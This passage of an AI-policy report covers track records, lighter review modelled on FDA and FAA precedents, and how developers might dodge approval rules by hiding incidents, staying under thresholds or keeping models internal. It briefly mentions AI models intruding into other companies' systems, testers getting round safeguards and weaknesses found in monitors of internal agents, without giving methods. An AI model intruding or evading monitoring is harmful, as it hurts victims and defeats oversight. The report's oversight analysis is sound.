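The formula also assumes that the next release is like the previous ones, which is least true when a model has new abilities. If eight of a developer's ten models were too weak to break into a well-defended company, their good behaviour is no evidence that a stronger model would behave well or that the safeguards would hold. Only the other two count, and two clean releases are compatible with a rate of up to 78%. When the developer releases a model with an ability that none of its predecessors had, it has no relevant past releases. A more capable model may also work unattended for longer and with more tools, so each release creates more opportunities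 for harm.

A company's record is better evidence about its habits than about its next model. A company that has monitored its tests well and reported its failures promptly will probably keep doing so, whatever its next model can do.

### Lighter review for trusted companies

Regulators in other fields have tried giving companies with good habits an easier review. In 2017 the FDA began a precertification pilot for medical software. The agency planned to allow products onto the market based partly on how much it trusted the manufacturer, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. Nine companies volunteered, and the FDA conducted "Excellence Appraisals" of them (Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*).

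The pilot ended in September 2022, when the FDA concluded that it lacked the legal authority to create the programme as planned. Its final report asked for a more flexible approach but did not describe a framework that would work, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* pointed out. The programme never became a regular route to market, so it can't show whether products from trusted companies would have been safe with less review.

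#### The petition for radiology AI

Harrison.ai, which makes software that helps radiologists read scans, asked the FDA for something similar in October 2025. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for each significant new product, which it gets by showing that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The petition would have let a company with one earlier clearance skip this step for later products in the same group, provided it trained users and monitored performance after sale. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the company blamed the existing process for a gap between the tools available in the United States and in Europe.

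On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. It said that holding a clearance may not show that a manufacturer is good at the process used to develop the cleared device, let alone the processes that future devices would need. Over several years, the agency had put every submission in one product category on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of these submissions came from manufacturers that already had a clearance for similar software (Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

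In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every applicant falls short at first, the FDA should reconsider what it expects. The figure can't settle this because it shows that experienced companies also received holds, but not whether they had fewer or smaller problems than new ones.

Harrison.ai also pointed out that such devices had caused few reported incidents. The FDA replied that false positives do not count as reported incidents and that its own reviews might partly explain the low number (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). Clean records under the Voting Rights Act were also hard to interpret, because federal review might have helped produce them.

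The FDA recommended a narrower alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer describes its future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission. Harrison.ai welcomed these plans but said they did not lower the standard of evidence for software that looks for many diseases at once. An AI authority could use a similar plan to let a developer fix bugs without waiting for approval, as long as the updated model stayed below an agreed score on tests of dangerous abilities.

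#### Delegated aircraft certification

American aviation went further by letting manufacturers do some of the regulator's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised company employees to act on its behalf, and Boeing had an in-house unit for this from 2009. The FAA left much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing during certification, including work on MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017, and crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

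In 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on the FAA delegating too much oversight to Boeing, as well as on Boeing concealing information from the FAA. Earlier 737s had been flying for about 50 years, but their record was no evidence that software they did not have was safe. An AI developer with a long record of safe chatbots would be in a similar position when it released its first model that could run a cyberattack alone.

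Delegation does not always end badly. No passenger died in an accident on an American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, and the FAA relied on delegation throughout that period. It may work well for familiar parts of an aircraft but badly for new ones. Congress moved in that direction in 2020, when it restricted the FAA's freedom to delegate checks on critical systems before the agency had validated the assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing took years to regain the FAA's trust. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting the company issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it did not begin sharing that job with Boeing again until September 2025.

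### What to offer a careful developer

If coverage never ends, the regulator gives a developer no reward for being more careful than the law requires. A chance to leave gives the developer a reason to invest in monitoring and fix problems early. It also corrects a formula that covers too much, as the Voting Rights Act's did when it reached the utility district in Texas. Saving the regulator's time was a strong argument for letting local governments leave when 12,000 of them needed approval, but it is weaker for AI because so few companies are at the frontier. If the two most careful companies left, the regulator might no longer review some of the world's most capable models.

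The conditions for leaving coverage should match the reason for it. Phillips and colleagues defended the bailout partly because its conditions covered the same things as the formula, such as discriminatory tests and voter participation. If a law covers a developer because its models broke into other companies' systems, two years without another intrusion are relevant to whether coverage should end. But if the law covers a model because it can design a pathogen, the developer's good record does not reduce that ability.

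Full exit from coverage is only one possible reward for a clean record. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, two with significant new abilities and eight that are updates, and an ordinary review takes 30 days.

| Reward | What the authority still reviews before release | Total delay in a year | What sends the developer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All ten models | 300 days | Not applicable |
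| Faster review, in 10 days | All ten models | 100 days | A late or false report |
| Lighter review | The two models with new abilities | 60 days | An update that goes beyond the agreed plan, or an incident the developer fails to fix |
| Full exit | Nothing | 0 days | A serious incident, or a model with a dangerous new ability |

In this example, lighter review saves more time than faster review, and officials still fully review the two models for which the developer's record is least informative. But lighter review requires distinguishing an update from a model with new abilities, so the authority would need to run a short test on each update or check the developer's own test. Faster review avoids that problem, but the authority would have to speed it up by giving the developer priority rather than by dropping tests, and priority saves little time if most developers have it.

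Full exit has the weakest safeguard, because officials may learn of a new ability only after the developer has released the model. Bringing the developer back under coverage is then too late for that model, especially if the developer has published the weights. A law that offered full exit could still require approval before a developer published weights or released a model above a new capability threshold, but this would be close to lighter review.

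For ten years after a bailout, the Voting Rights Act let the court reopen the case and restore coverage if the place did anything that would have disqualified it. An AI law would need something quicker than a lawsuit, such as a notice from the authority that took effect at once, with a hearing for the developer within 30 days. The law should not return developers to coverage for every accident, since nearly half of the careful developers in the earlier example would have one within 30 releases. A developer that hides an accident should lose its exit from coverage even if the accident alone would not have that effect, because otherwise developers close to leaving coverage would have a strong reason to hide accidents.

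## How developers respond to approval and coverage rules

A developer can stay out of an approval regime by hiding an accident, but there are easier ways, most of them legal. It can train a slightly smaller model, keep its best model for its own staff, or lobby for a different threshold. No country has yet required prior approval for frontier models on the grounds that they have dangerous abilities, so most of the measured evidence comes from other industries, and much of the discussion of AI developers below is conjecture.

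### Hiding incidents

Suppose a developer that reports a serious incident must then get approval for its releases, and approval costs *C*. If the developer hides the incident, someone finds out with probability *d*, and the developer then needs approval anyway and pays a fine, *F*. Reporting costs *C*, while hiding costs *d* × (*C* + *F*) on average, so hiding is cheaper unless *F* exceeds *C*(1 − *d*)/*d*. If approval costs $50 million and the chance of discovery is 0.3, the fine has to exceed about $117 million.

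| Chance of discovery | Extra fine needed when *C* is $50 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million |
| 30% | $117 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |

A 30% chance of discovery may be generous, since victims may not notice an intrusion or be able to tell whose model was responsible.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). If a hidden incident counts as one continuing violation, the maximum fine would reach $117 million after 117 days. A developer that expected to be caught within a month would risk at most $30 million, so hiding the incident would still be cheaper.

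Lawmakers could make discovery more likely by protecting employees who report violations. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents, while New York's AI law has no equivalent. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the federal bill for the same omission.

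They could also make reporting cheaper. If a developer that reports promptly bears only half the cost of approval, perhaps because its reviews are shorter, the fine needed in the example falls from $117 million to about $33 million. If it bears 30% of the cost or less, no extra fine is needed.

American aviation gives a similar advantage to people who report safety problems promptly. Since the 1970s, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report these problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, although it can still find that a violation occurred. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly protect reports of near misses but not of attacks that harmed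 someone. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain, though. NASA removes names from its reports, but there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident might still identify the company.

The calculation also leaves out reputation, criminal charges for lying to officials, and honesty. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that some of the victims had missed, but at the time, disclosure would not have required it to seek approval for its releases.

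### Stopping just below a threshold

Some of the best evidence that companies avoid thresholds comes from France. A French company with 50 or more workers had to set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and report its labour contracts to the government every month, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax data from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of companies just below 50 workers and a sharp drop at 50. American data showed no such bulge. France also had fewer large companies than the pattern among small ones predicted. From these gaps, the paper estimated that the duties cost companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

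Some of these companies may have under-reported their number of workers. Moreau (2019), in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, argues that French companies had a reason to do this, so part of the apparent change was only evasion.

An AI developer could stay just below a compute threshold in the same way. For example, a developer planning to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations could cut this to 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid the American threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the cut would set it back about two months, which is worse than one 30-day review but might be better than several. A leading developer planning to use 5 × 10^26 operations would fall about a year and a half behind, so it would have much less reason to cut. In France, too, only companies that would otherwise have been slightly above the threshold had a strong reason to stay below it.

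Nobody has shown that AI developers keep models below compute thresholds to avoid regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that they might, and described several techniques that could improve a model without taking it over a threshold. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold. No known model exceeded the American one, but training runs of that size were only just becoming practical, so this isn't evidence of avoidance. Outsiders would also struggle to detect avoidance, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

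Lawmakers can reduce the incentive by adding duties gradually, as the FRONTIER Act does with its three tiers. FAI, a think tank, explains that a developer in the middle tier would need an auditor to certify that it follows a safety framework of its choice, while only developers in the top tier would need a licensed body to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. Moving into the top tier could still be expensive.

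Rules can also cover models that perform like larger ones. A May 2024 version of SB 1047 included models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer could not have avoided this test just by training more efficiently, but it would have had to predict its model's performance before training. Legislators later replaced the test with one based on compute and cost.

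### Splitting companies and products

A company could also try to divide itself or its products into pieces that each fall below a threshold. A draft statute by Ball would prevent this for a threshold of 25 million monthly users by adding together the users of "substantially similar offerings" and of companies under common control. A developer with two similar chatbots that each had 15 million users, with no overlap, would therefore be counted as having 30 million. The FRONTIER Act's rules on affiliates and fine-tuning serve the same purpose.

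These rules work less well when independent companies agree to divide the training of a model between them. Congress could treat companies that plan a model together as one developer, but it would have to word the rule carefully. Otherwise, a start-up that only downloaded a public model could become responsible for the original developer's work.

### Keeping a strong model for internal use

If a rule applies only at release, a developer can avoid it by using its best model internally and selling a weaker one that doesn't need approval.

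Developers already use strong models internally before releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that built them. But developers began using models internally without an approval requirement, because the models were useful. Whether a requirement would make them keep models internal for longer is conjecture.

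If approval rules led developers to keep models internal, officials could end up knowing less about the most dangerous ones. Customers, researchers and journalists can find problems with a public model, but they can't see an internal one. According to Kwon and Casper, internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request.

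Several existing and proposed rules may let developers avoid oversight by keeping a model inside the company. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that companies offer to others and that have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a model used only by its developer. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word.

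Regulators also have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. New York makes large developers register, but registration doesn't identify their internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how long internal models work without human direction, how much of the company's computing power they use, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They would also report test results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

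One risk is that a company will speed up its own work after learning how heavily a competitor uses internal models. But outside inspection can be useful. David Rein of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Relabelling and bundling updates

A developer can also present a significant new model as a series of small updates. California and New York let large developers set their own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures. The EU's code of practice likewise relies on the developer to judge whether changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes could add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment.

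Suppose an update needs approval if it scores at least 5 points higher than the previous version on a cyberattack test. A developer that releases a 2-point update every month never needs approval, even though the model's score rises by 24 points in a year. If the law instead compares each update with the last approved version, the third update needs approval because the total increase is 6 points.

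Slow reviews may also encourage developers to save up improvements and submit them together. There would be fewer reviews, but users would wait longer for improvements, including security fixes. An agreed plan for routine fixes, like the FDA's for medical software, would reduce some of these delays.

### Releasing early or in another country

People sometimes act early to avoid a restriction. The US Endangered Species Act limits logging where protected species live. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that North Carolina landowners near colonies of the red-cockaded woodpecker were more likely to cut down their trees, and to do so when the trees were younger, which kept the birds from moving in.

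AI developers might similarly release models early if a new law exempted existing models. The EU's AI Act gave general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, too late to qualify. This is only one case, and the EU did not require approval, so OpenAI had less to gain from releasing early than it would under a stricter law. A law could reduce the incentive by also covering older models that developers still offer, after a short grace period. That wouldn't reduce the incentive to publish model weights before the law took effect.

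Developers can also delay or withhold a product in a strict jurisdiction without moving their operations. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised concerns.

If the law covered every model offered in the United States, a developer could not avoid it by moving abroad unless it gave up American customers. But Americans could download open-weight models published abroad, and the United States does not seem to have a good way to prevent this on its own, short of blocking downloads.

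### Choosing a lenient evaluator

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, they may prefer those that find the fewest problems. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that the auditors did not take them all.

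The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. Half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%, and the plants also polluted less. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

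An AI law could copy most of this system. Anthropic's June framework suggests random assignment and pooled funding, and government testers could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests. The results might not carry over fully, because AI test scores depend more on the testers' skill than pollution measurements do. With few developers and evaluators, the same people would also keep meeting each other, even under random assignment.

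### Lobbying over the threshold

A developer can try to change the rule itself. It has reason to want a threshold that covers its competitors but not itself, although a large company might also support rules that its competitors would find harder to afford. Industry critics objected to the audits and data sharing in the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is instead pushing for audits of all frontier developers, the Associated Press reported in December.

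AI developers disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, including support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic's proposed formula for deciding which developers are covered would include Anthropic, so the company isn't simply trying to exempt itself.

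Outside pressure can also improve a rule. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said researchers, experts and civil society groups helped make the bill better than the June draft, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. Congress could make self-interested lobbying easier to spot by requiring officials to publish the evidence for each threshold and the comments they receive from developers.

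### Investing in safety and planning ahead

Some responses would make models safer. The Gujarat plants reduced their pollution once the regulator could expect accurate reports, and developers might fix more problems before a credible review. Voluntary testing has already led to some fixes. According to Charnock and colleagues, British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened.

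A rule that applies to competing developers can also make caution less costly. Suppose two developers each value another month of testing at $100 million because it would prevent accidents. A developer that waits alone loses $300 million of business to its competitor, so neither waits. If the rule makes both wait, each loses only $50 million and so gains $50 million overall, unless a foreign competitor takes their customers.

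Developers could also plan their releases more easily if they knew how long a review would take and what it required. Peters promised "clear, uniform" standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". But in November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under that proposal, developers would still have to follow stricter state rules.

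### Effects on competition

A costly approval process can favour large companies, as drug regulation suggests. A yearly cost of $50 million is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. The EU's 2018 privacy law, which applies to companies of all sizes, may have favoured large companies in this way. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology providers and the market for those providers became about 17% more concentrated.

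Exempting small companies can reverse this. Garicano and colleagues estimated that, if wages could adjust freely, the French rules would raise small companies' profits by about 7% and reduce large companies' profits by more than 1%. Large companies would hire fewer people, which would lower wages, and exempt companies would pay those lower wages without bearing the cost of the rules. Workers would lose the most. This effect would probably be small in AI, since an approval rule is unlikely to make the leading developers hire far fewer engineers. But an exempt start-up could benefit from releasing its models without waiting for approval.

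Developers just above the threshold would probably be at the greatest disadvantage. They would pay the full cost of approval with the least revenue of any covered developer, while competing with both exempt start-ups and much larger companies. If these developers are the main challengers to the leaders, a low threshold could protect the leaders even though it exempts small companies.

Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would help smaller ones. If evaluations cost $200 million a year in total and the covered developers had $100 billion in combined annual revenue, each would pay 0.2% of its revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $1 million. Delays would still be hardest on a company with only one model to sell, because the fee would not spread the cost of waiting for approval.
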